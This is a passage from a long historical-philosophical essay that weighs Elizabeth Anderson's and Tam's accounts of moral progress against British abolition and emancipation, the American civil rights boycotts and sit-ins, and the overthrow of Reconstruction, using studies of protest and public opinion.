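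White mobs then attacked Baptist and Methodist missionaries, whom they blamed for the revolt, and destroyed their chapels. William Knibb, a Baptist who had worked in Jamaica, returned to Britain and told packed meetings about the violence. In Scanlan's account, this second wave of violence forced Parliament to act because it showed that nobody could trust the planters to keep order. The Reform Act of 1832 had also changed Parliament by giving more people the vote and abolishing many of the tiny boroughs whose seats West Indian proprietors had been able to buy. Drescher counts more than 5,000 petitions to Parliament in 1833, with about 1.3 million signatures.

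The Emancipation Act that followed was generous to the owners. *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery*, also by Scanlan and published in EuropeNow, sets out the terms. The government borrowed £20 million, more than a third of its annual budget, to compensate slaveholders. The slaves got no money. From 1 August 1834 they became "apprentices" who had to go on working for their former owners. Field workers owed forty and a half unpaid hours a week until 1840, while domestic servants and skilled workers were to serve until 1838. As Beckles and Shepherd point out in *Freedoms Won*, the Act freed only children under six without conditions. Of the thirty-one members of Parliament who owned Caribbean plantations, twenty-nine voted for it. Because they stood to receive compensation, their votes are weak evidence that they had come to think slavery wrong.

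### Tam's critique

In her Lindley Lecture, Anderson presents the British abolition movement as correcting bias, partly by exposing the public to experiences that stir the conscience. She opens with John Newton, a former captain of slave ships. As the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* retells it, Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about his work, and he came to look back on it in horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously.

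Tam agrees that the ban of 1807 was moral progress and that the movement was crucial to it. She denies that the movement was what Anderson calls democratic moral inquiry, in which people wronged by a norm confront the powerful directly and as equals. The society's founders were white Britons, and so were most of the people who signed petitions or gave up sugar. At best they represented the slaves, who had no equal chance to show their own worth and commitment. A few Black men who had been slaves took part. Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano published books and belonged to the Sons of Africa. But they were a small minority, and Cugoano called himself an African, not a Briton. He also differed from the society in wanting to abolish slavery itself.

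Tam also denies that the public had a moral error to correct. American defenders of slavery such as Thornwell and Fitzhugh argued that it was right, whereas their British counterparts mostly avoided the question of justice and told Parliament that the nation's prosperity depended on the trade. She takes this as a sign that Britons knew slavery was evil long before 1787 and did nothing about it. Even Newton may have changed his mind before the movement began, although historians dispute this. The confession he published in 1788 may show only that he had found the courage to say what he already believed.

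In her view, a social norm held these people back. She borrows the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account, in which a group has a norm when its members have jointly committed themselves to a principle and everybody knows it. Each member then owes it to the others, and only to them, to comply, whatever he privately thinks of the principle. This obligation rests on shared expectations, so "that is what we do" can justify wearing black to a funeral but could never justify murder. Fear of punishment doesn't fully explain why people comply, since they can feel ashamed of breaking a norm when nobody is watching.

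If this is right, outsiders are badly placed to change a group's norm, even when it harms them. The reasons for change have to come from members of the group, address other members and appeal to something the group already values. Tam calls this "We"-reasoning. Before the 1770s, she says, Britons took pride in secure property, overseas trade and the wealth of the empire, and the slave trade seemed to serve all of these. In the later debate both sides agreed that British honour meant freedom, but the trade's defenders were referring to the freedom to buy and sell, and abolitionists to freedom from another man's arbitrary power.

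The abolitionists cited a 1772 judgment to show that their view was the truly British one. James Somerset, a slave who had run away in London, had sued to stop his owner from shipping him to Jamaica, and Lord Mansfield ruled for him. The ruling was narrow, but the public took it to mean that English law did not recognise slavery. Granville Sharp, who had organised Somerset's case, called slavery a "national sin". Many people thought Quakers odd, so those in the society stopped writing as Quakers and addressed their readers as fellow Britons. Campaigners called the planters "colonials", as if they were foreigners. According to Tam, the long lists of signatures mattered because they showed each Briton that the others now expected the trade to end.

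Tam is right about who did the campaigning, at least up to 1807. In that respect the campaign resembled advocacy for beings that cannot protest, a comparison that Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities, has drawn. Her claim that the public already knew better is harder to accept. To show how widely Britons had shared the old norm, she quotes Robert Bisset, a Scottish writer, who said in 1805 of an earlier generation that "no opponent of arbitrary power ever questioned the justice of Negro slavery". If Bisset was right, those people had not seen the injustice at all, which is the blindness Anderson describes. Others did call the trade a necessary evil, but whether an evil is necessary is the sort of question on which self-interest distorts people's judgement.

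Much of the evidence for honour as a cause comes from campaigners' own writing. It shows what they expected to move their readers, but we can't be sure that it did. Clarkson's shackles, and the society's printed plan of the slave ship *Brookes* with its rows of bodies, could shock people who didn't care about Britain's reputation. Tam writes that millions signed the petitions and so forced Parliament to act. But Drescher's figures suggest about half a million signatures at most before the 1807 ban, and the biggest wave came fifteen years before it.

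### The reply from the colonies

A defender of Anderson can say that slaves were part of this history from the start. There would have been no Somerset ruling if Somerset had not run away. Sharp had taken up the cause seven years before the ruling, after he met Jonathan Strong, a young slave whose owner had beaten him nearly blind and thrown him into the street. Tam grants much of this, and even says that Mansfield would not have ruled as he did if slaves' resistance had not taught white people to see them as persons. But she replies that slaves had resisted for centuries, so their resistance cannot explain why the breakthrough came between 1787 and 1807.

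This seems right for the ban on the trade. The rising in Saint-Domingue may even have delayed the ban by frightening members of Parliament. But Tam's account stops in 1807, and the reply is much stronger for emancipation. Slaves rose in Barbados in 1816 and in Demerara in 1823, and the Jamaican revolt came less than two years before the Act. Gabriel (2023), in the *Introduction* to a history of how Americans debated British emancipation, calls the slaves' resistance decisive for the Act's passage.

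Calling the revolt "decisive" may be too strong, because British opinion was already moving against slavery. Britons had sent Parliament more than 5,000 petitions against it in the winter of 1830–31, most of a year before Sharpe's strike. Jamaican slaves heard of this agitation, partly from planters who raged about it in front of them, and it encouraged them to think the King was on their side. The campaign therefore helped to cause the revolt, which then made the campaign more urgent. Without the revolt, Parliament might well have gone on asking colonial assemblies to make slavery milder.

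The revolt was expensive, and ministers had reason to fear another, which is enough to explain a concession. Sharpe's followers had also asked for wages, which was evidence against the long-standing claim by defenders of slavery that freed slaves would not work. The treatment of the missionaries stirred British chapels at least as much. Congregations that had heard for years about flogged slaves now heard that fellow Baptists were in danger of their lives. To that extent, the slaves' action moved Britons through loyalty to people like themselves, which fits Tam's suggestion that slave resistance and "We"-reasoning worked together.

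### Honour and moral capital

Kwame Anthony Appiah had already used honour to explain abolition in *The Honor Code* (2010), which Tam draws on. He argued that the British came to see slavery as a stain on the nation, and that working people also felt it as an insult to themselves because it treated manual labour as fit only for slaves. This would help explain why so many artisans signed petitions on behalf of people they had never met. Tam thinks Appiah treats honour only as an emotion strong enough to make people act, whereas she thinks it gives members of a group real reasons. A reviewer of Appiah's book in The New York Review of Books reported that four knowledgeable friends were highly sceptical that a sudden shift to new forms of honour had ended duelling, foot-binding and British slavery.

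One reason for doubt is that Britons had cared about their honour long before any of them thought that slavery damaged it. The historian Christopher Brown addresses this timing in *Moral Capital* (2006). In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview in Asterisk, he traces the movement to the American Revolution and its aftermath, which created new political and moral values. During the conflict, each side accused the other of hypocrisy about slavery. After the British lost the war and most of their American colonies, many wanted to show that their empire still deserved respect, and opposing the slave trade was a way to do so. Brown uses "moral capital" to mean the prestige that people gain from supporting an admired cause and can use for other purposes. Evangelicals such as Wilberforce, for example, also wanted to reform British manners and religion, and antislavery made them look less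 like killjoys.

Brown's explanation better accounts for why the campaign began in the 1780s, and it doesn't require the campaigners to have been insincere. It does show how much depended on events that had little to do with slaves. Honour is also a flawed guide to what people owe others, because it can be satisfied too early. After 1807 Britons congratulated themselves on ending the slave trade while hundreds of thousands of people remained enslaved in British colonies. AAIHS's *Distinguishing Abolition from Reform* describes a modern example of the same self-congratulation, a tweet in which the British Treasury claimed that living citizens had helped pay to end the slave trade. The claim rested on a debt that the government finished paying off only in 2015, but the borrowed money had gone to the slaveholders.

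### Whether abolition paid

Eric Williams, a historian who later became the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery mainly because it was no longer worth keeping economically, and that talk of conscience hid this. Profits from slavery had helped to pay for Britain's industrial growth, he wrote, but the new industries no longer needed the planters. In his account, the West Indies were in decline after the American Revolution and grew more sugar than they could sell, and manufacturers resented the tariffs that protected the planters.

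In *Econocide* (1977), Drescher rejected Williams's argument and argued that abolition had harmed Britain's economy. He showed that the West Indies accounted for a larger share of British overseas trade in the years before 1807 than they had before the American Revolution. The slave trade also remained profitable, and the historian Roger Anstey estimated that British slave traders had made nearly 10 per cent a year on their investment between 1761 and 1807. Sugar prices were low in 1806 and 1807, as Williams said, but Drescher attributed this to the war and thought it temporary. Britain also later spent heavily on naval patrols against other countries' slave ships, which is hard to explain if it was only pursuing profit.

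Drescher is more convincing on the ban of 1807. Williams is more persuasive on 1833, when the sugar colonies mattered much less to an industrial economy, though their owners were still strong enough to extract £20 million in compensation. A weaker version of Williams's thesis is also consistent with the profit figures. Scanlan summarises it as the view that industry gave wealthy Britons a source of capital that did not depend on plantation crops. Drescher himself found the keenest opponents of slavery in places like Manchester that new capital had transformed. As in the northern United States, argument worked best on people who had little to lose from abolition. The planters stood to lose a great deal and gave way only when Parliament outvoted and paid them.

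### What the freed people meant by freedom

Edward Stanley, the minister who introduced the abolition plan in 1833, called it a "mighty experiment". In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson asks what people thought the experiment was testing. Most white observers wanted to know whether former slaves would keep growing sugar without the whip. Gabriel shows that American abolitionists judged the results by whether the freed people were more industrious and whether their morals, schooling and religion had improved.

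These standards left out what the freed people wanted. Wilberforce had hoped that they would become a "happy peasantry", but Scanlan argues that few abolitionists meant farmers with their own land. Most imagined grateful plantation workers under white guidance, an idea that slaveholders had promoted first. Joseph Sturge, a Quaker who campaigned against apprenticeship, and his co-author Thomas Harvey wrote that a labourer on regular wages would be better off than a small farmer. Planters wanted to pay these labourers as little as possible. Abolitionists and planters disagreed more about cruelty and pay than about who should work for whom.

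The apprentices began to object within days. In August 1834 some of those at Coffee Grove, a plantation in British Guiana, offered to work two hours a day without pay. They thought this was ample rent for their houses and gardens, and wanted wages for any further work. Hundreds of others gathered in a nearby churchyard, where Damon and his companions raised a flag. They refused to go back to work unpaid and demanded to see the governor. He came with soldiers and confirmed that apprenticeship was the law, and they dispersed. According to EuropeNow, a court found them guilty of having "illegally declared and asserted and insisted that they were free". Damon was hanged, and his former owner later claimed more than £16,800 in compensation.

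In Jamaica, apprentices took their complaints to magistrates whom the British government had sent to supervise the system. In *A Mighty Experiment*, Griffith-Hughes (2003) concluded from their statements that the apprentices knew their rights under the new law. They complained about their work and intrusions into their personal lives, but most of all about their provision grounds, the plots where slaves had grown their own food. Slaves had no legal title to these plots, but custom had allowed them to pass them on to their heirs. Many magistrates were little help because they relied on the planters for meals and lodging when travelling round their districts.

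Apprenticeship ended everywhere in 1838, two years early for field workers. Campaigners in Britain had denounced it as slavery under another name and published reports of floggings and of cruelty in Jamaican prisons. Parliament responded by putting the colony's prisons under the governor's control. Griffith-Hughes explains that the Jamaican Assembly, which the planters dominated, then voted to end the system to rid itself of interference from London. The planters gave up two years of unpaid labour to escape supervision, so their concession does not show that they had changed their minds about their workers.

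Once fully free, many Jamaicans left the estates or worked on them only part of the time. They bought or rented small plots, often in villages that missionaries had helped to found, and grew food to eat and to sell. Those who stayed bargained over wages and sometimes struck. Griffith-Hughes thinks the planters drove people away by trying to keep control through coercion, when better treatment would have served their own interests. By the 1840s the island produced about half as much sugar as it had before emancipation. According to History in Focus, most abolitionists had not expected so many people to leave, and they blamed the planters and the government for the result.

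Many white observers took the decline in sugar output as proof that Black people were lazy or unready for freedom, but output measured how well freedom suited the planters. Anderson argues, in Tam's summary, that the freed people were acting on an ideal that white people claimed to admire. A free man was supposed to be his own boss, and a family growing its own food came closer to this than a gang of hired cane-cutters did. After years of forced labour, it was also reasonable to want rest, time to recover from injuries and a life at home.

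A comparison with Antigua suggests that freed people's leverage over planters depended partly on having somewhere else to go. Antigua skipped apprenticeship and freed its slaves outright in 1834, which King's Collections' *The apprenticeship system* calls a bold measure that met with success. But estates occupied nearly all the good land there, so planters could expect most people to keep working for them, and sugar output held up. Jamaica had mountains and unused land, which gave freed people there more leverage, though those in Antigua had no less reason to want their own farms.

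In Haiti, former slaves had defeated Napoleon's army and declared independence in 1804, so they no longer had to persuade any masters. Their first rulers still tried to keep field workers on the plantations, but many left for small plots when they could. The idea of freedom as independent farming was therefore not unique to Jamaica.

So the refusal did change what freedom meant in practice, as Anderson holds. Her further claim, that the freed people's part in these struggles partly corrected racist perceptions, is harder to support from the British case. Scanlan reports the historian Thomas Holt's argument that officials turned to ideas of Black incapacity after the sugar economy failed, but Scanlan thinks such ideas had shaped the plan for emancipation from the beginning. On either account, British officials drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the experiment to the one Anderson thinks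 it supported.

Planters who could not get labour on their terms looked for it elsewhere. According to Green's *Emancipation to Indenture*, more than half a million workers, most of them from India, came to the British West Indies under indenture between 1834 and the First World War. Indentured labour weakened the freed people's leverage in British Guiana. Plantation workers struck against a wage cut in 1842 and won, but when they struck against another in 1848, indentured immigrants kept many estates running and the strike failed.

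## The boycotts and sit-ins of the American civil rights movement

The bus company in Montgomery, Alabama, unlike the planters of British Guiana, could not replace the people it depended on. In 1955 about three-quarters of its passengers were Black. They had to sit at the back, and drivers made them stand when white passengers ran out of seats. These rules were a small part of Jim Crow, the system of law and custom that had kept Black Southerners separate from and subordinate to white Southerners since the late nineteenth century.

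### The Montgomery bus boycott

Jo Ann Robinson, who taught English at Alabama State College and led the Women's Political Council, warned the mayor in May 1954 that the buses could not operate if Black people stopped riding them. On 1 December 1955 police arrested Rosa Parks, a seamstress and civil rights activist, for refusing to give up her seat to a white man. Robinson and a few helpers spent that night copying tens of thousands of leaflets that called for a one-day boycott. Almost every Black passenger stayed off the buses the following Monday, and a mass meeting that evening voted to carry on. Martin Luther King, a 26-year-old Baptist minister, became the boycott's leader.

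At first the boycotters asked for changes that would have left segregation in place. They wanted polite drivers, Black drivers on mainly Black routes, and seating by order of arrival, with Black passengers filling the bus from the back and white passengers from the front. Mobile, another city in Alabama, already seated passengers this way. According to King, the company's lawyer objected that Black people would boast of a victory over whites. So the company objected partly because the demand came from Black people.

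The bus company lost at least 30,000 fares a day. It cut routes and raised its fare from ten cents to fifteen. Downtown shops also lost sales, and a group of white businessmen tried to arrange a settlement. The boycotters walked or used a car pool of about 300 vehicles. Many white women drove their Black maids to and from work, even after the mayor publicly asked them to stop, evidently because they needed their maids more than they wanted to break the boycott.

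Montgomery's bus company gave way before the city did. In April 1956, after a Supreme Court decision that many people read as a ban on bus segregation, the company told its drivers to stop enforcing segregation. City officials threatened to arrest the drivers and got a state judge to order the company to keep segregating. Unlike the company, the officials lost no fares. White voters had elected them, and they had joined the White Citizens' Council, an organisation formed to defend segregation. Prosecutors had also indicted nearly ninety boycott leaders under an old law against boycotts.

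A lawsuit finally resolved the dispute. Fred Gray, a young Black lawyer, had filed it in federal court in February for several women whom drivers or police had mistreated. The Supreme Court ruled for them in November, on the same day that a state judge banned the car pool. The boycott ended after 381 days, when the federal order reached Montgomery.

A sceptic could therefore say that the lawsuit succeeded where the boycott failed. The city commissioners conceded nothing and only obeyed a court order. One of the plaintiffs, Claudette Colvin, had refused to give up her seat nine months before Parks did, and she could have sued without a boycott. But the boycott made it very hard to claim that Black residents were content with the buses, and it gave them an organisation with money and experience.

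### The lunch-counter sit-ins

On 1 February 1960, four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and stayed after the staff refused to serve them. By mid-April, students had held sit-ins in more than sixty cities. Most of these lunch counters were in department stores and cheap variety stores, which sold goods to Black shoppers but would not serve them at the counter. Clark and Coy (2015) note that Nashville's department stores also made Black shoppers use separate bathrooms.

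A sit-in kept other customers from eating, and trouble at the counter kept some out of the shop. Black residents often boycotted the stores at the same time. The political scientist Joseph Luders argues that a business in this position compares the cost of disruption with the cost of conceding. Conceding could be expensive too, because white customers might go elsewhere.

*Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015) tested whether sit-ins helped to desegregate lunch counters in 334 Southern cities. Between 1 February and 14 April 1960, 66 of these cities had sit-ins, before any of them had desegregated a counter. By the end of 1961, 90 of the 334 had done so. The study controlled for other factors that might explain both protest and success, such as the number of Black students, Black incomes, the strength of civil rights organisations and the local vote for strict segregationists.

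With these factors held constant, a sit-in multiplied the odds of desegregation by about five. A city with a one-in-six chance of desegregating (odds of one to five) would then have an even chance. The effect was nearly as large when Biggs and Andrews compared cities only with others in the same state. Sit-ins in nearby cities also made desegregation more likely, perhaps because some merchants gave in before protesters arrived.

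The study also supports the idea of economic leverage. Desegregation by the end of 1961 was more likely where Black residents had more money to spend in total. An increase in their total income from $4 million a year, the figure for the median city, to $22 million made the odds almost five times as high. An organisation of white segregationists in the county cut the odds of desegregation in 1960 by about five-sixths. None of the cities in four Deep South states had desegregated by the end of 1961, regardless of how much their shops stood to lose.

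Biggs and Andrews could not assign sit-ins to cities at random, so some unmeasured difference between the cities may account for part of the effect. The estimate fell to 2.8, just short of statistical significance, when they left out one measure of Black employment. They also counted a single desegregated lunch counter as success. Still, the study period ended before the famous pictures from Birmingham and the federal law against segregation in shops and restaurants, so neither can explain the result. Biggs and Andrews expect protest to have less effect when its targets do not depend on the protesters.

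Store managers were also afraid to act alone. In Austin, the managers of two national chains would not serve Black customers unless locally owned stores did too, because they did not want to be singled out as Yankees. Nashville's merchants solved this problem by opening the counters at six stores together, without telling the press beforehand. Shared expectations, the obstacle Tam describes, held these managers back regardless of their private views on segregation, so persuading them one at a time would not have been enough.

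Nashville also offers a rare example of a protester's question getting a moral answer. On 19 April 1960, after a bomb had wrecked the home of the students' lawyer, several thousand people marched to City Hall. Diane Nash, a student, asked Mayor Ben West whether he thought it was wrong to discriminate against people because of their colour. He said yes, and agreed that the lunch counters should be open to everyone. West later said he had answered as a man and not as a politician. The stores opened their counters about three weeks later. They had lost a great deal of business by then, so his answer may only have made it easier for them to give in. For West, disruption seems to have worked as Anderson hopes, by bringing him face to face with somebody who was entitled to a reply, though he may already have held the same opinion for years.

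### King's argument for tension

In 1961 and 1962, King joined a campaign against every kind of segregation in Albany, Georgia. The police chief arrested protesters by the hundred but avoided beating them in public, and the city conceded almost nothing. King concluded from this failure that protesters needed a narrower target over which they had leverage. In Birmingham, Alabama's largest city, he and his colleagues focused on shops. Few Black residents there could vote, but they made up about 40 per cent of the population, and King thought they spent enough to make the difference between profit and loss for many shops.

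Shops had already responded to pressure in 1962, when Black students organised a boycott. That autumn, some merchants took down their "whites only" signs to avoid demonstrations, then put them back once the threat had passed. The city commission cut off its money for a food programme that served mostly poor Black families. Both sides could apply economic pressure, but the boycotters were more likely to go hungry as a result.

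The new campaign began on 3 April 1963, in time to hurt Easter sales. Police arrested King on Good Friday. In jail he read a statement by eight white clergymen who called the demonstrations "unwise and untimely" and urged Black residents to negotiate and use the courts. His reply became known as the "Letter from Birmingham Jail".

King agreed that negotiation was the aim. He wrote that a nonviolent campaign should first establish the facts, then try to negotiate, then prepare its members to accept blows without hitting back, and only then turn to direct action. In Birmingham, the merchants had broken their promises, and direct action was meant to create enough tension to force "a community which has constantly refused to negotiate" to face the issue. He compared this tension to the discomfort Socrates caused by questioning people's beliefs, and insisted that protesters only brought an existing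 conflict to the surface.

King's letter contains much of Anderson's theory. He wrote that privileged groups seldom give up their privileges voluntarily, and that the oppressed have to demand their freedom. Following the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, he added that an individual may see the moral light, but groups tend to be less moral than individuals. His word "seldom" fits the weak reading of Anderson better than the strong one.

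King used "tension" for both the discomfort Socrates caused by showing people that their beliefs conflicted and the pressure a boycott put on a merchant with an empty shop. People could relieve that discomfort only by thinking or by walking away, whereas the merchant could relieve the pressure by making a deal. King's argument explains very well why the merchant would negotiate, but it does not show that he would change his mind about segregation.

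In *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), a book about why racial segregation damages democracy, Anderson makes the stronger claim about the movement. As Tam reports it, Anderson argues that boycotts and blocked roads interrupted the routines through which white Southerners got what they wanted. On this account, disruption broke through "walls of complacency, insularity and ignorance" and started negotiations. The negotiations did happen, but it is less clear that ignorance had been the obstacle, since Birmingham's merchants knew that their signs enforced segregation.

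### Birmingham's merchants and the television audience

By late April the campaign was running out of adults willing to go to jail, partly because they could lose their jobs, so the organisers turned to schoolchildren. On 2 May police arrested hundreds of them. The next day Eugene "Bull" Connor, the commissioner in charge of the police and fire departments, used dogs and high-pressure hoses on the marchers in front of photographers and television crews. The jails were soon full, so Connor could no longer stop a march by arresting everyone in it. On 7 May crowds of young people filled the shopping district while the city's leading businessmen met nearby, and the businessmen agreed to negotiate seriously.

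The settlement came on 10 May. Merchants promised to desegregate lunch counters, fitting rooms, toilets and drinking fountains within ninety days and to give Black workers some better jobs, starting with sales clerk positions. The two sides also agreed to form a committee of Black and white residents. The campaign had wanted the merchants to get all charges against protesters dropped, but it accepted the protesters' release on bail. Connor and the mayor denounced the deal. The next night, bombs went off at King's motel and his brother's house.

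Sidney Smyer, the property developer who led the white negotiators, said he was still a segregationist but not a fool. By his own account, he had made a concession without changing his views on segregation.

Pressure from outside Birmingham also contributed to the deal. The Kennedy administration had sent Burke Marshall, head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, to mediate, and cabinet members telephoned executives whose companies had interests in the city. In the Prindle Institute interview, Anderson says that Northerners were embarrassed by the violence they saw on television, and that Northern companies pressed their Southern branches to desegregate because the pictures were bad for business. The boycott and the damage to Birmingham's reputation hurt the same merchants in the same week, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

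In Washington, however, the pictures and the spread of protest clearly mattered more than shops' revenue. The Justice Department counted 758 demonstrations in the ten weeks after the settlement. On 11 June, President Kennedy told a television audience that civil rights was a moral issue, and also that discord was burning in every city. He said that events in Birmingham and elsewhere had "so increased the cries for equality" that no legislature could prudently ignore them. Eight days later he sent Congress the bill that became the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned segregation in restaurants, hotels and theatres nationwide. Kennedy gave both moral and prudential reasons in his speech, and there is no good way to tell how much each contributed to the bill.

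In *The Power of Social Movements in Effecting Change*, a Columbia News interview, the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams defends King's belief that Jim Crow would not end until the world had to look at violence against peaceful protesters. She also gives an example that involved no economic pressure. In 1955 white men in Mississippi murdered Emmett Till, a Black fourteen-year-old from Chicago. His mother held an open-casket funeral and had the press photograph his body. She could not pressure the killers or the jury that acquitted them by withholding cooperation, but the photographs reached a very large public, and many young Black people who later joined the movement remembered them.

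King's critics accused him of provoking violence, and he replied that this was like blaming a robbed man for having money. The comparison is only partly fair, because a robbed man doesn't plan on being robbed, whereas the organisers chose Birmingham partly because they expected Connor to lose his temper. They were not responsible for what he did, but their method depended on his behaving badly in front of cameras.

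### Which protests moved white voters

*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) examines how protests reached people who never saw one in person. Wasow argues that a minority with little power can use disruption to get an issue into the news, and that its tactics affect whether reporters cover the story as one about rights or disorder. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 per cent in December 1962 to 48 per cent in mid-1963.

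Wasow compared changes in the Democratic share of the presidential vote between 1964 and 1972, when the Democrats were the party more closely associated with civil rights. He counted a county as exposed to a protest if one had taken place within 100 miles in the two years before the election. In counties that were at least 90 per cent white, nonviolent Black-led protests raised the Democratic share by about 1.6 percentage points. Protests in which the protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

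These counties might have differed in other ways, so Wasow also used the weather. After a white gunman killed King on 4 April 1968, violent protest broke out in well over a hundred places, but less often where it rained. Rain that week should not have affected the presidential election seven months later except by keeping people off the streets. Using rainfall to predict where violence occurred, he estimated that the violence reduced the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in these mostly white counties. Rain before the assassination, or later in April, had no similar effect on the vote. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about three-quarters of simulations of the election without that violence.

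The difference between nonviolent and violent protest is more convincing than the exact numbers. Rain falls over whole regions, so nearby counties are not fully independent tests. Simpler comparisons for April 1968 gave a loss of less than two points. The simulation also assumes that if King had lived, the rest of the campaign would have stayed much the same, which nobody can know. A vote for Humphrey is also only indirect evidence of a voter's views on race.

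Ryan Enos, a political scientist interviewed by the Stanford Social Innovation Review, cautions against applying the result to later protests, because the destruction was far greater in the 1960s and racial attitudes were different. He and two colleagues had found that local support for school spending rose after the 1992 Los Angeles riot.

### Winning attention and losing sympathy

Most Americans at the time thought that even peaceful protest was a mistake. In 1961 Gallup asked whether sit-ins, "freedom buses" and other demonstrations would help or hurt Black people's chances of integration in the South, and 57 per cent said they would hurt. In June 1963, a month after the Birmingham settlement, 60 per cent said that mass demonstrations would hurt the cause of racial equality. By May 1964 the figure was 74 per cent. These questions were about tactics, so a supporter of civil rights might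 have answered "hurt". But Gallup also found that most people who had heard of the planned March on Washington, the peaceful rally of August 1963, viewed it unfavourably.

Over the same months, support for the protesters' demands grew. In Gallup polls, the share of people favouring a law that would give everyone the right to be served in hotels, restaurants and similar places rose from 49 per cent in June 1963 to 61 per cent early in 1964. People could dislike the demonstrations and still conclude that the demand behind them was fair, or that meeting it was the quickest way to end them.

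In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff studied this kind of reaction in six experiments. Participants learned about a protest for a cause such as animal rights or opposition to abortion. The protesters used either moderate tactics or harmful or highly disruptive ones, such as blocking a motorway or vandalising property. The more extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments, and support for its cause in five. Participants tended to think these tactics immoral, felt less connected to the protesters and identified with them less. Activists face a dilemma because the same tactics can attract publicity and put pressure on institutions.

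The experiments measured what people thought immediately after learning of one protest. They could not show what happens when a protest goes on for months, or when it makes an issue too prominent for a government to ignore. They also counted both damage and peaceful obstruction as extreme, whereas Wasow's results suggest that the difference between the two matters.

Eric Shuman and colleagues found a more favourable effect in *Disrupting the System Constructively* (2021). Among people who resisted a movement's aims, nonviolent protest that broke rules raised support for concessions more than either violent or wholly conventional protest. It seemed to work when people felt the disruption but believed the protesters meant well. In a 2024 review, Shuman and other colleagues concluded that peaceful protest is good at mobilising sympathisers, while more disruptive protest can move resistant people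 to support a change in policy. Something close to this happened in Birmingham. These findings also suggest that worthiness matters, since students in their Sunday clothes were harder to mistake for people who only wanted to cause trouble.

### How much white opinion changed

A lasting change in belief would be better evidence for Anderson than a deal with merchants. *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes* (Mazumder 2018) claims to find one. It uses surveys of more than 150,000 people, conducted between 2006 and 2011, to compare white respondents from counties with and without civil rights protests in the early 1960s. Those from the protest counties were more likely to support affirmative action and to identify as Democrats, and expressed less racial resentment.

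Biggs, Barrie and Andrews (2020), in *Did local civil rights protest liberalize whites' racial attitudes?*, gave good reason to doubt that the protests were responsible. Mazumder had not controlled for college education, although students led many of the protests and graduates tend to hold more liberal views on race. When they added measures of college education and some other county characteristics, the estimated effect on support for affirmative action fell from 2 percentage points to about 1. Only one of the nine combinations of outcome and protest measure still showed a statistically significant effect. Mazumder had also identified protests only from *The New York Times*, which missed many of them.

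Local protest may still have had a lasting effect. The estimates for affirmative action were positive in all 486 versions of Biggs and colleagues' analysis, and errors in recording where protests took place could hide a real effect. The comparison would also miss any change that television brought to the whole country, because that change would appear in counties both with and without protests.

National surveys show a large change, but much of it came before the protests. The National Opinion Research Center found that fewer than a third of white Americans in 1942 thought Black and white children should attend the same schools. About half thought so in 1956, and more than three-fifths in 1963. Over the same years, support among white Southerners grew from about one in fifty to nearly one in three. War service, schooling, migration and the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation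 are possible causes. The movement may have speeded up the change, but the change was already under way before 1955.

The change in white Southerners' views after they began living under the new rules is stronger evidence that concessions can change beliefs. In 1963, 61 per cent of white parents in the South told Gallup that they would object to sending their children to a school with even a few Black pupils. By 1970 only 16 per cent said so. Some parents had probably just learned to hide their objections from interviewers, but a fall of this size in seven years suggests that many also found integration easier to live with than they had expected. The economic historian Gavin Wright describes similar surprise in *Sharing the Prize* (2013) among businessmen, who had feared losing white customers but saw Southern retail sales grow after desegregation. This looks like one of Anderson's experiments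 in living, except that most of the white participants had not agreed to take part.

White opinion moved much less on what the government should do. *Racial Attitudes in America* (Schuman et al., 1997) showed that nearly all white Americans eventually endorsed integrated schools in principle. Yet white support for federal enforcement of school integration fell from about two-fifths in 1964 to a quarter in 1978. Some who opposed enforcement may have objected to federal power or to busing children across town rather than to integration, while others accepted integration in principle but did not want anyone to enforce it.

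Expanding Black voting rights provoked a more direct reaction. The economist Tabellini and his co-authors studied the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which Congress passed after television showed police attacking peaceful marchers in Selma, Alabama. The act increased registration among both Black and white Southerners, especially where Black candidates won seats on county commissions. The results suggest that the act worsened white people's racial attitudes for a long time.

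## The overthrow of Reconstruction: disruption in the service of domination

The Voting Rights Act restored a right that Black Southerners had held and lost. In 1867 Congress made most of the former Confederate states write new constitutions and let Black men vote on them. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 forbade states to deny the vote because of race. The historian Eric Foner estimates that about 2,000 Black men held public office during Reconstruction, including two United States senators. Black ministers were prominent in politics, and they now preached in churches that Black people ran. In South Carolina, the number of Black Methodists worshipping in biracial churches fell from 42,000 before the war to 600 by the end of Reconstruction, according to W. W. Norton's *What visions of freedom did the former slaves and slaveholders pursue*.

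The Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *After Slavery* explains that Northern Republicans hoped the freed people would become independent farmers and prove that free labour worked. Planters saw emancipation as a crisis of labour control. Carl Schurz, who toured the South for the president in 1865, reported that nineteen out of twenty white Southerners he asked thought Black people would never work without physical compulsion. Planters had hoped to replace Black workers with white immigrants, but few came. The freed people therefore had leverage as workers, and for a few years they had sheriffs and judges who would protect them when they used it.

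### Colfax and Mississippi

Both parties claimed to have won Louisiana's election of 1872, and each had its own officials for Grant Parish. In the spring of 1873 Black Republicans occupied the courthouse in Colfax, the parish seat, and dug trenches around it. On Easter Sunday about 150 armed white men attacked with a small cannon and set the building on fire. They shot many of the defenders coming out, and that night they killed most of their prisoners. Three white men died, and estimates of the Black dead range from about 60 to 150.

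Federal prosecutors indicted nearly a hundred of the attackers but convicted only three. In *United States v. Cruikshank* (1876), the Supreme Court threw out those convictions, partly because it held that the Fourteenth Amendment protects citizens from state governments and not from private citizens. By then white Louisianans had formed the White League, an armed organisation that worked openly for the Democrats. In September 1874 several thousand of its members defeated the state's police and militia in New Orleans and held the statehouse until federal troops arrived.

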